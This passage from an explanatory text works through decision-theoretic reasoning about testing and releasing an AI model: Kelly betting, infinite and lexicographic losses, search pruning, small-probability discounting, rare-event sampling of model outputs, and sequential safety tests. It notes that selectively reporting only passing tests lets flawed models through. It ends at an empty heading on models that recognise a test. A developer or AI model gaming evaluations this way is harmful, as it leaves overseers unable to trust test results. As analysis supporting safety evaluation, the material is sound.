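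Folding back also gives the 20% if the analyst writes the logarithm of wealth, instead of wealth itself, at the final outcomes. Kelly's reason for using the logarithm was that logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He denied that it had anything to do with how the gambler values money. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* goes further and treats growth over time as the right basis for choice, arguing that an arbitrary utility function can justify reckless behaviour.

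The economist Paul Samuelson thought this went too far. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he accepted that Kelly's gambler is virtually certain to end up richer after enough bets, but denied that this makes the strategy best, or even approximately best, for any finite number of bets. The rare cases in which another strategy wins may outweigh all the others. His counterexample was utility proportional to a power of wealth, for which Kelly's fraction is never the best one, no matter how long the series of bets.

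The 60% bet shows how much the choice of utility matters. Folding back produces every row of this table, and in each case it recommends the same fraction at every bet:

| What the gambler maximises on average | Stake | Expected growth per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 100% | 20% | total loss |
| Square root of wealth | 38.5% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Logarithm of wealth | 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
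| Minus 1 divided by wealth | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Kelly had made part of Samuelson's point himself. If the game stops after a set number of bets, he wrote, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximise expected money, because a loss one week does not reduce what he can bet the next. Staking everything leads to ruin only when the stake includes the means of making later bets, which is why continuation value matters so much in the developer's case.

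Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's approach for investors but concedes that the objections are theoretically correct. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, with each run starting from 1,000 and each bet returning an average of 14% on the stake. Kelly's rule had a median result of 17,269 and ended with more than a hundred times the starting sum in 166 runs, but its worst run finished at 18, a 98% loss after 700 favourable bets. Staking half as much gave a median of 8,043, a worst result of 145, and only one run above a hundred times the starting sum.

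Ziemba points out that Kelly's gambler never goes completely bankrupt without borrowing, as long as money is infinitely divisible, because the gambler never bets all of it. With logarithmic utility, no possible gain could justify a bet that has any chance of leaving the gambler with nothing.

### What goes wrong when the loss is infinite

An infinite loss for ruin is workable for Kelly's gambler, who can always avoid ruin. The developer can also avoid a flawed release, as long as holding is perfectly safe. If the loss from a flawed release is infinite, every plan that might release a flawed model has a value of minus infinity, so the best choice is to hold at once, which has a value of 0.

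An infinite loss makes the test worthless unless it is perfect. With any finite loss, a better test extends the range in which testing is the best plan. The developer's test, which catches 90% of flawed models, is worth running at losses up to 41,600. If it caught 99%, the limit would be 416,000, and at 99.9%, about 4.2 million. With an infinite loss, even a test that missed only one flawed model in a billion would leave the developer with an expected value of minus infinity. Treating such tiny probabilities as zero would avoid this, but it causes other problems.

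Now suppose that holding also carries some risk of ruin. Perhaps the model would help to prevent some other disaster, or a careless competitor will release something worse if this developer waits. Even if the risk is one in a million, holding is also worth minus infinity. Every option then has the same score, so the developer has no basis for choosing between a 2% risk of ruin and a 0.0001% risk. Kolobov and colleagues describe the same problem for an ascent of Mount Everest. If death is worth minus infinity and every route carries some risk of it, every plan has an expected value of minus infinity.

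This failure is easy to spot because the tree fills up with minus infinities. Folding back can also go wrong when every node has a finite value, as an example from Piunovskiy shows. A player first loses x units, where x is a whole number drawn at random with probability proportional to 1/x². The player then has two ways to try to win it back. The safe way returns exactly x. The risky way returns 2x with probability ¾ and loses another 2x with probability ¼, so it also returns x on average.

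The two options tie at every node, so folding back permits either one, but they differ when judged from the start. The safe option always leaves the player with a total of zero. The risky option leaves a net gain of x three times out of four and a net loss of 3x otherwise. Large values of x are likely enough that the expected gains and losses are both infinite, so their difference is undefined. Piunovskiy counts such a plan as infinitely bad, arguing that it is more sensible to call all such plans equally bad than equally good.

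Another of his examples shows that the player may need to remember the past. The player receives a random gain or loss with the same kind of distribution, then returns to a fixed position and may claim a bonus of any size. A player who remembers an earlier loss can claim a bonus that cancels it exactly. If the bonus depends only on the current position, the sum is again undefined, and the plan counts as infinitely bad under Piunovskiy's convention. In an ordinary tree, the player would gain nothing by remembering a loss they can no longer affect.

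Both examples require unbounded gains and unbounded losses. If the model bounds either one, the calculation never adds plus infinity to minus infinity, and these two failures disappear. They can still occur if an analyst treats both the possible benefits and the possible harms of a technology as unlimited, even if no single outcome is infinitely good or bad.

### Putting survival first

A developer who refuses to trade any risk of ruin for ordinary gains can keep two scores for each plan, the probability of ruin and the expected value of everything else, without using infinite numbers. The developer chooses the plan with the lower probability of ruin and, if those probabilities are exactly equal, the one with the higher expected value. Such preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing later letters only when the earlier ones match.

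*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that these preferences violate continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, continuity requires some mixture of the best and the worst to be exactly as good as the middle one. In the release example with a loss of 10,000, holding is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.99% chance of ruin and a successful release otherwise. For somebody who puts survival first, no such gamble exists, because any chance of ruin makes the gamble worse than holding, and with no chance of ruin the successful release is better than holding.

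Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that anyone who drops the continuity axiom but keeps the others still ranks gambles by expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call "Safety First", under which any gamble with some chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any gamble with none. The list then needs only two numbers: a safe outcome worth u has utility (0, u), and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). The expected value of the first number under a plan is minus the probability that the plan ends in the unsafe outcome.

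Folding back relies on the independence axiom, and lexicographic preferences satisfy it. We can check this with the earlier identity, U′ − U = q × (S′ − S). The plan's value U and the sub-plan's value S are now pairs of numbers, and the identity holds for each number separately. Multiplying the pair S′ − S by a positive probability q does not change which of its numbers is the first nonzero one, or the sign of that number. So improving the sub-plan at a later node also improves the whole plan.

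So the analyst averages both numbers at each chance node and keeps the lexicographically best pair at each decision node. This strict order avoids the earlier trouble with two scores, which arose because neither had priority. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the corresponding result for processes that may go on forever, provided future rewards are discounted, and conclude that the fundamental properties of optimal plans do not rely on continuity.

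Kolobov and colleagues do the same thing in two passes. The first folds back the highest probability of reaching the goal and removes every action that gives a lower probability. The second folds back the lowest expected cost among the remaining actions, using probabilities conditional on eventually reaching the goal.

Suppose that in the release example, holding the model carries a 0.3% risk of ruin that a sound release would remove. The developer could not rank the options with infinite losses, but can with two scores. After a flag, releasing carries a 15.5% risk and holding 0.3%, so the developer holds. After a pass, releasing carries a 0.226% risk, which is less than 0.3%, so the developer releases. The total risk of the test branch is 0.116 × 0.3% + 0.884 × 0.226%, or 0.235%. This is lower than the 0.3% risk of holding at once, so the developer should test the model and release it if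 it passes.

The second column of figures shows what happens if the risk of holding is 0.22% instead.

| Plan | Risk of ruin if holding carries 0.3% | Risk of ruin if holding carries 0.22% |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 2% | 2% |
| Hold at once | 0.3% | 0.22% |
| Test, release only after a pass | 0.235% | 0.2255% |
| Test, release only after a flag | 2.07% | 1.99% |
| Test, release either way | 2% | 2% |
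| Test, hold either way | 0.3% | 0.22% |

The developer holds at 0.22%, because that is less than 0.2255%. Holding reduces the risk of ruin by about one chance in 18,000 and gives up a gain of about 83. The developer would still hold if the gain were 83 million, because strict priority requires giving up any gain, however large, for even the smallest reduction in the risk of ruin.

Strict priority also makes the recommendation very sensitive to the probability estimates. The recommendation flips when the risk of holding crosses 0.226%. If the chance of a hidden flaw were 1% instead of 2%, it would flip at 0.112%. Nobody can estimate either probability well enough to be confident which side of the threshold the developer is on. Estimated probabilities will also rarely give two options exactly the same risk of ruin, so the second score, which contains all the benefits of releasing the model,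 will seldom affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic aims suit only goals that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Even the Everest climbers are a doubtful example, because someone who put survival strictly first would climb only if staying home were at least as dangerous.

For a single tree with fixed probabilities, a large enough finite loss leads to the same plan as strict priority. In the original release example, where holding is safe, any loss above 41,600 is enough to make the developer hold. If holding carries a 0.3% risk, the two plans match once the loss exceeds about 840, and the developer tests. If the risk is 0.22%, they match only once the loss exceeds about 1.5 million, and the developer holds. Kolobov and colleagues prove that their planning problems always have such a threshold, though they know of no principled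 way to find it in advance. In 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500, which they chose by inspection, produced plans that were best by both standards. Solving with the finite penalty was also at least ten times faster.

A penalty below the threshold gives no guarantee about the risk. Kolobov and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. One costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while the other costs 1 but ends in a dead end half the time. With a dead-end penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so folding back treats them as equally good. An analyst who uses a large finite loss in place of strict priority should therefore calculate the chosen plan's probability of ruin separately.

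## Skipping branches before they are evaluated

An analyst who folds back a tree evaluates every branch before discarding any. This takes little effort in the release example, but larger trees quickly become unmanageable. In backgammon, two dice can produce 21 rolls and a player has about 20 ways to play each one, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by about 400.

Programs for such trees skip branches without evaluating them when something already known suggests that those branches cannot matter. Pruning compares two values the analyst has already computed, so it needs no limit on how good or bad an outcome could be. Skipping usually needs such a limit, and when a decision may end in an unrecoverable outcome, the limit on losses is often the figure people know least about.

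### Cutoffs at chance nodes

In a game without chance, one good reply by the opponent is enough to rule out a move. Suppose a player has found a move worth 4 and is examining a second. If one reply limits the second move's value to 3, the player can reject that move without looking at the other replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, although it is a form of skipping, because the other replies never receive a value.

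Chance nodes are harder to skip than nodes where a player chooses. Veness and Blair (2007) explain in *Effective Use of Transposition Tables in Stochastic Game Tree Search* that a single branch can be enough to justify skipping a player's node, but at a chance node the program has to show that the weighted sum of all the branches is too low or too high to matter.

Ballard (1983), in *The \*-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, found a way to skip branches of a chance node when every final outcome lies within a known range. In his example, a chance node has four equally likely branches and all values lie between 0 and 10. The program has evaluated two of the branches, at 5 and 3. The node is therefore worth at least (5 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2 and at most (5 + 3 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 7. A player who already has a move worth 7 or more can skip the remaining two branches.

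Now suppose that values still cannot exceed 10 but have no lower limit. The node is still worth at most 7, so a player with a move worth 7 can still reject it. But the lower bound of 2 no longer holds, because either unexamined branch could make the average arbitrarily low. The program cannot show that the node is worth choosing until it has found a value, or at least a lower bound, for both branches.

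The same reasoning works when the branches have different probabilities, and Hsu, in *Chance Node Searching*, gives the general formula. Let P be the total probability of the branches evaluated so far, and K the sum of their values multiplied by their probabilities. If every value lies between a floor F and a ceiling C, the node is worth

at least K + (1 − P)F and at most K + (1 − P)C.

Ballard's basic procedure, Star1, also uses these bounds further down the tree. Before starting on the next branch, the program calculates how low that branch's value must be for the node to be no better than the player's alternative. Suppose values run from −10 to 10, a node has three equally likely branches, the first is worth 2, and the player has a move worth 4 elsewhere. If the second branch is worth 0 or less, the node cannot beat 4, since (2 + 0 + 10) / 3 = 4. The program can therefore abandon the second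 branch as soon as the search shows that its value is at most 0, without finding the exact figure.

An improved procedure, Star2, first evaluates one option beneath each branch. If the opponent moves next, the value of any reply is an upper bound for that branch, because the opponent can always choose that reply. These bounds are usually well below the highest possible value, so cutoffs come sooner.

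In Ballard's simulated trees with 20 branches at each node, Star1 examined about 80% of the final outcomes on average and Star2 about 42%. Veness and Blair tested both on 50 positions from a dice game played on a five-by-five board. A full search visited an average of 37.8 million nodes per position, Star1 14.8 million and Star2 6.1 million. Hauk, Buro and Schaeffer report in "*-Minimax Performance in Backgammon" that Star2 let strong backgammon programs search to depth 5 instead of 3 under tournament conditions. The programs did this without "risky forward pruning", which means ignoring moves that merely look bad.

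Skipping branches in these ways does not change the chosen move, provided that the assumed range of values is correct. In a game, the rules guarantee the range. Veness and Blair score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and no position can be worse than a certain loss.

### Rejecting needs a ceiling, accepting needs a floor

A developer deciding whether to release a model has no fixed rules that limit the possible losses. Whether this matters depends on whether the developer wants to reject or accept an option without evaluating it.

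A developer can reject an option without evaluating it fully if an upper bound on its value is below the value of another option. When a flawed release loses 200, releasing at once is worth 94. A perfect test would flag every flawed model and no sound one, so testing first is worth at most 0.98 × 95 − 0.02 × 5 = 93. The developer can therefore reject the whole test branch without knowing how accurate the real test is. This upper bound doesn't depend on the size of the loss, because a developer with a perfect test never releases a flawed model.

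To accept an option before fully evaluating it, a program needs a lower bound on the option's value. Ballard describes an "unusual form of cutoff" for the last option at the first node of the tree. Once the lower bound on that option exceeds the value of every alternative, the program can choose it and stop without knowing its exact value. He considers this especially useful when a player has few options, as in casino blackjack.

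In the release example, suppose the only options are releasing and holding, and holding is worth 0. The developer has evaluated the 98% branch, where the model is sound, and it adds 98 to the expected value of releasing. The outcome in the 2% branch, where the model is flawed, could be worth anything from the worst possible loss up to 100. If the worst loss is 200, releasing is worth between 94 and 100, so it beats holding and the developer can skip the flawed branch. If the worst loss is 10,000, releasing is worth between −102 and 100, and the developer has to evaluate the branch. The developer can skip it whenever the worst loss is below 4,900, since 2% of 4,900 is 98.

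A wrong floor is particularly hard to catch. If somebody enters a range of −200 to 100 when the true loss is 10,000, the program stops after the 98% branch and recommends release. It never evaluates the branch where an engineer might have noticed the mistake. Ordinary folding back at least requires somebody to write a value at the end of that branch.

A floor can also come from the structure of the tree. If the decision maker chooses next, the value of any available option is a floor for that branch, because they can always take that option. After a flag, the developer can hold the model for a value of −5, so the flag branch is worth at least −5 even if the loss from a flawed release has no known limit. With a loss of 10,000, this floor and the value of releasing after a pass are enough to show that testing first is worth at least 63.2. That is more than the value of either releasing at once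 or holding, so the developer can choose to test first without evaluating a release after a flag. The value of −5 is a floor only if the developer can hold safely, which would not be true if the harm could occur before they can act on the flag.

The order of evaluation also affects how many branches can be skipped. Ballard suggests that a program might examine the likelier branches first, because they have more influence on the average, but adds that it should weigh this against the chance of finding an extreme value elsewhere. When the loss is 10,000, it is better to start with the rare branch. That branch contributes −200, and the likely branch, with a probability of 98%, can add at most 98, so releasing at once is worth no more than −102. The program can therefore reject it after one evaluation, instead of the two it would need if it started with the likely branch.

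### Dropping rare branches

Ballard's cutoffs skip a branch only when it cannot change the choice. An analyst who is short of time may do something cruder, leaving out the rare branches and averaging the rest. If the omitted branches have a total probability of d, the error is at most

d × (C − F).

The average of the remaining branches and the average of the omitted branches both lie between F and C, so they differ by at most C − F. The omitted branches have a combined weight of only d.

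Leaving out the flawed branch makes releasing at once appear to be worth 100. If losses cannot exceed 200, the error is at most 6 (2% of 300). If losses can reach 10,000, the error can be as large as 202 (2% of 10,100). To keep the error below 1, the analyst could drop branches with a total probability of up to 0.33% in the first case, but only about 0.01% in the second.

Even a large error in a plan's value may be harmless if it doesn't change the ranking. Testing first leaves the developer with a 0.2% risk of the loss. If the loss is 10,000, ignoring that risk raises the plan's value from 63.2 to about 83, but testing first is the best plan either way. If the loss is 50,000, the plan is worth −16.8 and the developer should hold, but an analyst who ignores the risk would still value the plan at about 83 and recommend it. Whether a probability is small enough to ignore therefore depends on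 the size of the loss and the gap between the best two plans.

### Ignoring small probabilities on principle

Some philosophers recommend ignoring very small probabilities even when the calculation would be easy. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in response to the St Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximises expected money would pay any finite sum to play, but almost nobody would do this.

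Monton (2019) gives the main modern defence in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He considers this game alongside Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for a small payment. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest makes paying look worthwhile. Monton argues that, in some situations, people who maximise expected utility will needlessly and very probably end up "poor and on death's door". He concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

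Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason. When a probability is tiny, the available evidence may be too weak to distinguish it from zero, so rounding it down can be reasonable. This argument seems more persuasive for a stranger's promise of magic than for a software flaw, because engineers have some idea of how often such flaws occur.

Writers disagree about how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Monton thinks that people may set their own thresholds, and his is far lower: he would ignore the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, which is below one in a quadrillion. The 2% risk in the release example and the 0.2% that remains after testing are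 both far above all three thresholds.

However, the result depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose a company ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.5%. It would count a 2% chance of a hidden flaw in the model. But if its engineers split that 2% into twenty separate causes, each with a probability of 0.1%, the company would ignore them all, and releasing at once would seem to be worth 100 even though the total risk is unchanged. With more than 200 equally likely causes, even Buffon's threshold would exclude the risk from the calculation.

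*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) gives a more extreme case. A player receives K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some very large N. The game is obviously worth playing, since the player can lose at most a dollar. But each outcome has a probability below the threshold, so the rule leaves the player with nothing to evaluate.

Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem. One possible reply is to treat two outcomes as the same if the decision maker is indifferent between them. This merges the twenty causes back into a single 2% risk if they all lead to the same loss. But if the losses differ even slightly, such as 10,001, 10,002 and so on, the causes count as separate outcomes again.

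Another problem is that the simple rule gives no weight to free improvements. Kosonen compares a very small chance of a million dollars with no chance of anything. The first might turn out better and can't turn out worse, but someone who ignores the small chance has no reason to prefer it. Similarly, a developer with a free fix for one of the twenty causes would have no reason to apply it, although applying all twenty fixes would be worth 202 if the loss is 10,000.

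More careful versions of the rule avoid some of these problems. A developer could, for example, ignore the worst 0.5% of cases taken together instead of examining each outcome separately. Most of the 2% risk would then still count, however many causes the engineers listed. But Kosonen finds that even the more plausible versions violate independence, the axiom that folding back relies on.

Ignoring small probabilities can make staged choices inconsistent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm before release, and 20% of models that set it off are flawed. Releasing a sound model gains 100, releasing a flawed one loses 10,000, and holding is worth 0. The developer ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.5%. At the start, the chance of an alarm followed by a flawed release is only 0.2%, so the developer ignores it. The developer therefore plans to release even if the alarm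 sounds, because holding would seem to give up about 0.8, from the 0.8% chance of an alarm on a sound model. If the alarm does sound, however, the chance of a flaw is 20%, which is too high to ignore. Releasing is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10,000 = −1,920, so the developer wants to hold.

Somebody could profit from this, because the developer would pay 0.5 at the start for a binding commitment to release, and then pay again to cancel it if the alarm sounds. In every case, the developer ends up worse off than if they had planned to hold after an alarm and paid nothing. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

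Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, examines several ways to avoid this kind of exploitation and concludes that the money pump for independence undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. Monton answers a related objection by arguing that people should evaluate similar choices together. This helps when a developer faces a long series of small risks that may add up to a large one, but Kosonen argues that it does not work against this money pump. Defenders of ignoring small probabilities can still insist that paying Pascal's mugger is more absurd, but they must then accept a rule under which folding back and planning from the start may give different answers.

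### Simulations that miss the disaster

Programs also skip branches by chance. When a tree is too large to evaluate in full, a program can simulate a plan many times, choosing branches at random, and average the results. The simulations may never reach a rare disaster, in which case the average leaves it out.

The plan to test first and release only after a pass has a true value of 63.2. It has a 0.2% chance of ending in disaster, which loses 10,000. The chance that 100 simulated runs contain no disaster is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%, and the average is then about 83. If exactly one run ends in disaster, which happens about 16% of the time, the average is about −17. The estimates are correct on average over many batches, but a single batch of 100 runs almost never comes close to the true value.

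If the loss is 50,000, the developer should hold, but 82% of such simulations would make the plan look excellent. It takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, and about 50,000 to estimate the 0.2% probability of disaster with a typical error of a tenth of its value.

A tree-search program usually divides its runs among many branches, so each one may get far fewer than 100. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) describes a search method that records the distribution of simulated results at each point instead of only their average. One test problem is a road network where the faster roads carry a small risk of a crash with an extreme penalty. A full distribution lets the program give more weight to bad results than an average would, but it still omits any crash that none of the runs reached.

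### Sampling disasters on purpose

Importance sampling makes rare events more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the true probability of a run x and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. As *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) sets out, the estimated probability of a disaster after N runs is

(1/N) × the sum of p(x) / q(x) over the runs that end in disaster.

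If the altered simulation produces the 0.2% disaster half the time, each disaster gets a weight of 0.002 / 0.5 = 0.004. About 50 of 100 runs will end in disaster, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.004 / 100 = 0.2%, with a typical error of about a tenth of that value. Ordinary simulation needs about 50,000 runs for the same precision. This example is artificially easy because we needed to know the 0.2% already to compute the weight. The method is useful when a disaster results from many small steps whose individual probabilities are known but whose combined probability is not.

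Skipping branches can greatly reduce the number of runs needed in robotics. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a baseline failure rate of about 0.036% for the Go2 robot. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure, and 280,000 to produce 100. The evaluation therefore concentrates on more dangerous scenarios, while leaving every scenario some chance of being sampled.

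In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models, whose outputs vary randomly for the same prompt. They adjust a copy of the model until it produces the rare event more often, sample from the copy, and weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. They tested the method on two fairly small models, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they had estimated independently. Some of these events were as rare as one in a billion.

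The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the simplest kind of event, the appearance of particular tokens (words or fragments of words) in the output, at probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. This figure accounts for training the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

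An error of that size need not affect a decision. For one run with a loss of 10,000, a probability of one in ten million adds 0.001 to the expected loss, and a probability sixteen times higher adds only 0.016. Over a billion runs, though, the higher probability raises the expected number of failures from 100 to 1,600.

A more serious danger, according to Yang and colleagues, is that the altered model may miss some of the ways the event can happen. If two causes each have a probability of 0.1% and the simulation makes only one of them common, most batches of 100 runs will give an estimated risk of about 0.1% instead of 0.2%. The estimate may look precise because the runs contain many disasters, even though they all have the same cause.

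Earlier methods had trouble finding the event at all. According to Yang and colleagues, a technique by Angell and co-authors was 10 to 20 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for harmful outputs with a probability of about one in 10,000, but it needed examples of those outputs. The newer method needs no examples, but somebody still has to define the event in advance and give the program a signal that guides it there. The method therefore takes no extra samples of a kind of disaster that nobody has thought to define.

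## Testing before release

A safety test changes the developer's estimate of the risk, not the model itself. It is worth running if the new estimate can change the developer's decision. The release example has a single test, but a real developer can run several and decide after each result whether to stop testing.

### From a test result to a decision

The test branch is easiest to follow in odds. Before any test, the developer puts the chance of a flaw at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

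odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if flawed) / (chance of the result if sound).

The test flags 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by 9 and a pass divides them by 9. The odds become 9 to 49 (a probability of 15.5%) after a flag and 1 to 441 (0.23%) after a pass.

The next step is to find the best action after each result. If the probability of a flaw is p and a flawed release loses L, releasing is worth (1 − p) × 100 − p × L, and holding is worth 0. The cost of the test drops out because the developer has already paid it. Releasing is therefore better when

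p < 100 / (100 + L).

This release threshold is 33% for a loss of 200 and 0.99% for a loss of 10,000.

| What the developer knows | Probability of a flaw | Best action if the loss is 200 | Best action if the loss is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 2% | Release | Hold |
| The test flagged the model | 15.5% | Release | Hold |
| The model passed | 0.23% | Release | Release |

The last step is to average over the test results and subtract the cost of the test. The chance of a pass is 0.884. With a loss of 10,000, the value of releasing after a pass is 77.15, so the calculation gives 0.884 × 77.15 − 5 = 63.2, as before.

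### What a test is worth

If the loss is 200, the developer releases in every row of the table. The test cannot change that decision, so it has no value. If the loss is 10,000, the developer holds without the test but releases after a pass.

The value of information is the average, over the possible test results, of the best value available after each result, minus the best value available without the test. For a loss of 10,000, this is 68.2 − 0 = 68.2, which is the most the developer should pay for this test. For a loss of 200, it is 94 − 94 = 0. Even a perfect test would be worth only 4 at a loss of 200, compared with 98 at a loss of 10,000.

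*Sequential Decisions* presents it as a basic theorem of expected utility that waiting for free evidence is strictly better if the evidence might change a final decision. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) proves a closely related result for a software agent that can measure how badly its plan has failed before choosing what to do. Measuring has no value exactly when one action is certain to be best, whatever the damage. Greater uncertainty about the damage does not always make measuring more valuable, because the value depends on whether the likely results fall on both sides of the threshold where the best action changes.

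For a developer facing a loss of 10,000, with a single test available at a cost of 5, testing is the best choice if the initial probability of a flaw is between about 0.17% and 7.8%. Below that range, the developer should release without testing, and above it, the developer should hold. If a flag would also help engineers find and repair the flaw, the tree should include repair as an option after a flag, since leaving it out could make a useful test look worthless.

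### A second test and a third

Suppose the loss is 10,000 and the developer may run up to two tests, each costing 5. The tests are independent in the sense that if we knew whether the model was flawed, the first result would not help us predict the second.

A second test is useful only if the model passes the first. If the first test flags the model, a pass on the second would only bring the probability of a flaw back to 2%, and the developer would still hold. If the model passes the first test, a flag on the second would return the probability to 2% and lead the developer to hold, while another pass would reduce it to 0.025%. Running the second test after a first pass raises the value at that point from 77.15 to 82.53, after subtracting the test's cost.

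The best plan therefore releases only after two passes. A sound model passes both tests with probability 0.98 × 0.81 = 0.7938, and a flawed one with probability 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The developer always pays for the first test and pays for the second 88.4% of the time, so the plan is worth

79.38 − 2 − 5 − 4.42 = 67.96,

against 63.2 for one test. The chance of releasing a flawed model falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, though the developer also holds back more sound models.

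If a third test is available, a mixed result from the first two no longer settles the decision. One pass and one flag cancel out, so the developer is back at 2% with one test left. That position is worth 63.2, as it was at the start, because the cost of the first two tests has already been spent. Holding is worth 0, so the developer should run the third test.

This also makes a second test worthwhile after a first flag. That test had no value when it was the last one, but now a pass would lead to a useful third test. The best plan is to release after two passes or hold after two flags, whichever comes first, and it is worth 78.76. Someone who judged each test only by whether it could immediately lead to a release would stop at the first flag. Folding back finds the better plan because it also accounts for how a result can change the decision to test again.

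### When to stop testing

With no limit on the number of tests, only the difference between passes and flags matters.

| Tests allowed | Best plan at a loss of 10,000 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hold | 0 |
| One | Release after a pass | 63.2 |
| Two | Release after two passes | 67.96 |
| Three | Release at two passes, hold at two flags | 78.76 |
| No limit | Release when passes lead by two, hold when flags lead by three | 82.83 |

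The last plan uses about 2.5 tests on average. Under this plan, the developer releases the model if the chance of a flaw is below about 0.07%, rejects it if the chance is above about 91%, and otherwise keeps testing. If no more tests were available, the developer would release a model with a 0.23% chance of a flaw, because that is well below the release threshold of 0.99%. But another test is worth more than releasing the model immediately.

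Rules of this kind date from the Second World War. A lecture co-written by Chase Coleman describes how Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, analysts at a US government statistical group at Columbia University, encountered the problem that led Abraham Wald to sequential analysis. Wald's test tracks how much more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

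The saving can be large. The unlimited plan in the table releases 1.2% of flawed models and rejects 0.14% of sound ones. A developer who fixed the number of tests in advance would need eight, at a cost of 40, to do at least as well on both counts.

How much error is acceptable depends on the costs that Blackwell and colleagues included in their version of the problem, and Wald's error rates alone do not determine it. They gave explicit solutions for the developer's case, which has two actions, random sampling and a cost proportional to the number of observations. Their paper begins with the best procedure under a limit on the number of observations and then removes the limit, much as the table does.

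The answer consists of just two limits on p, with all the testing between them, because of how the best attainable value changes with p. Any plan has one expected value if the model is sound and another if it is flawed, so its value plotted against p is a straight line. The best attainable value at each p is the height of the highest line there, so the curve of best values never rises above a straight line segment joining two of its points.

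At p = 0, releasing immediately is best, since a test would only add a cost. Suppose releasing immediately is also best at some higher probability. Between these two points, the curve cannot rise above the line that joins them, and that line is the value of releasing immediately. So releasing immediately is best everywhere between them. The same argument works for rejection, starting from p = 1. Testing can only be best at probabilities between the release and rejection regions.

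*The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) reproduces the opening page of the 1949 paper, which assumes that the loss is "a known bounded function" of the action and the true state. A loss of 10,000 meets this condition, but an infinite loss, which makes any imperfect test worthless, does not. Large finite losses are less of a problem because each pass divides the odds by nine. If the loss rises a thousandfold, to 10 million, passes must outnumber failures by only four, instead of one, to get below the release threshold.

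Parmigiani also explains why the final decision does not depend on the rule for when to stop testing. If the rule uses only the results seen so far, it changes their probability by the same factor whether the model is flawed or sound, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. This works only if the developer counts every result. A developer who repeats the test until the model passes and reports only the pass has a 65% chance of getting a flawed model to pass within ten attempts.

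### When the second test repeats the first one's mistakes

All these gains from further testing assume independent errors. Suppose instead that the second test always gives the same result as the first. Requiring two passes is then worth 63.2 − 4.42 = 58.78, because the developer pays for the second test and learns nothing from it. A developer who believed the tests to be independent would put the chance of a flaw after two passes at 0.025%, when the true figure would still be 0.23%, about nine times higher.

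If the second test copies the first test's result with probability c and is otherwise independent, requiring two passes is worth 67.96 − 9.18c. This is less than the value of a single test once c exceeds about 52%.

The plan's value depends on which errors the tests share. If the second test misses every flaw that the first one missed but raises its own false alarms on sound models, the plan is worth 49.96. This is less than with an exact copy of the first test, because the developer rejects more sound models without catching any more flawed ones. If the tests share their false alarms but miss different flaws, the plan is worth 76.78. A second test should therefore look for flaws in a different way, even if its false alarms overlap with those of the first.

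A blind spot shared by all the tests also limits how much testing can reduce risk. Suppose one flawed model in ten has a flaw that no available test can detect, so these models pass as often as sound ones. However many tests a model passes, the chance that it is flawed cannot fall below about 0.2%, and no amount of testing would justify release if the loss exceeded 49,000. If the tests' errors were independent, enough passes would justify release at any finite loss.

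### Models that recognise a test

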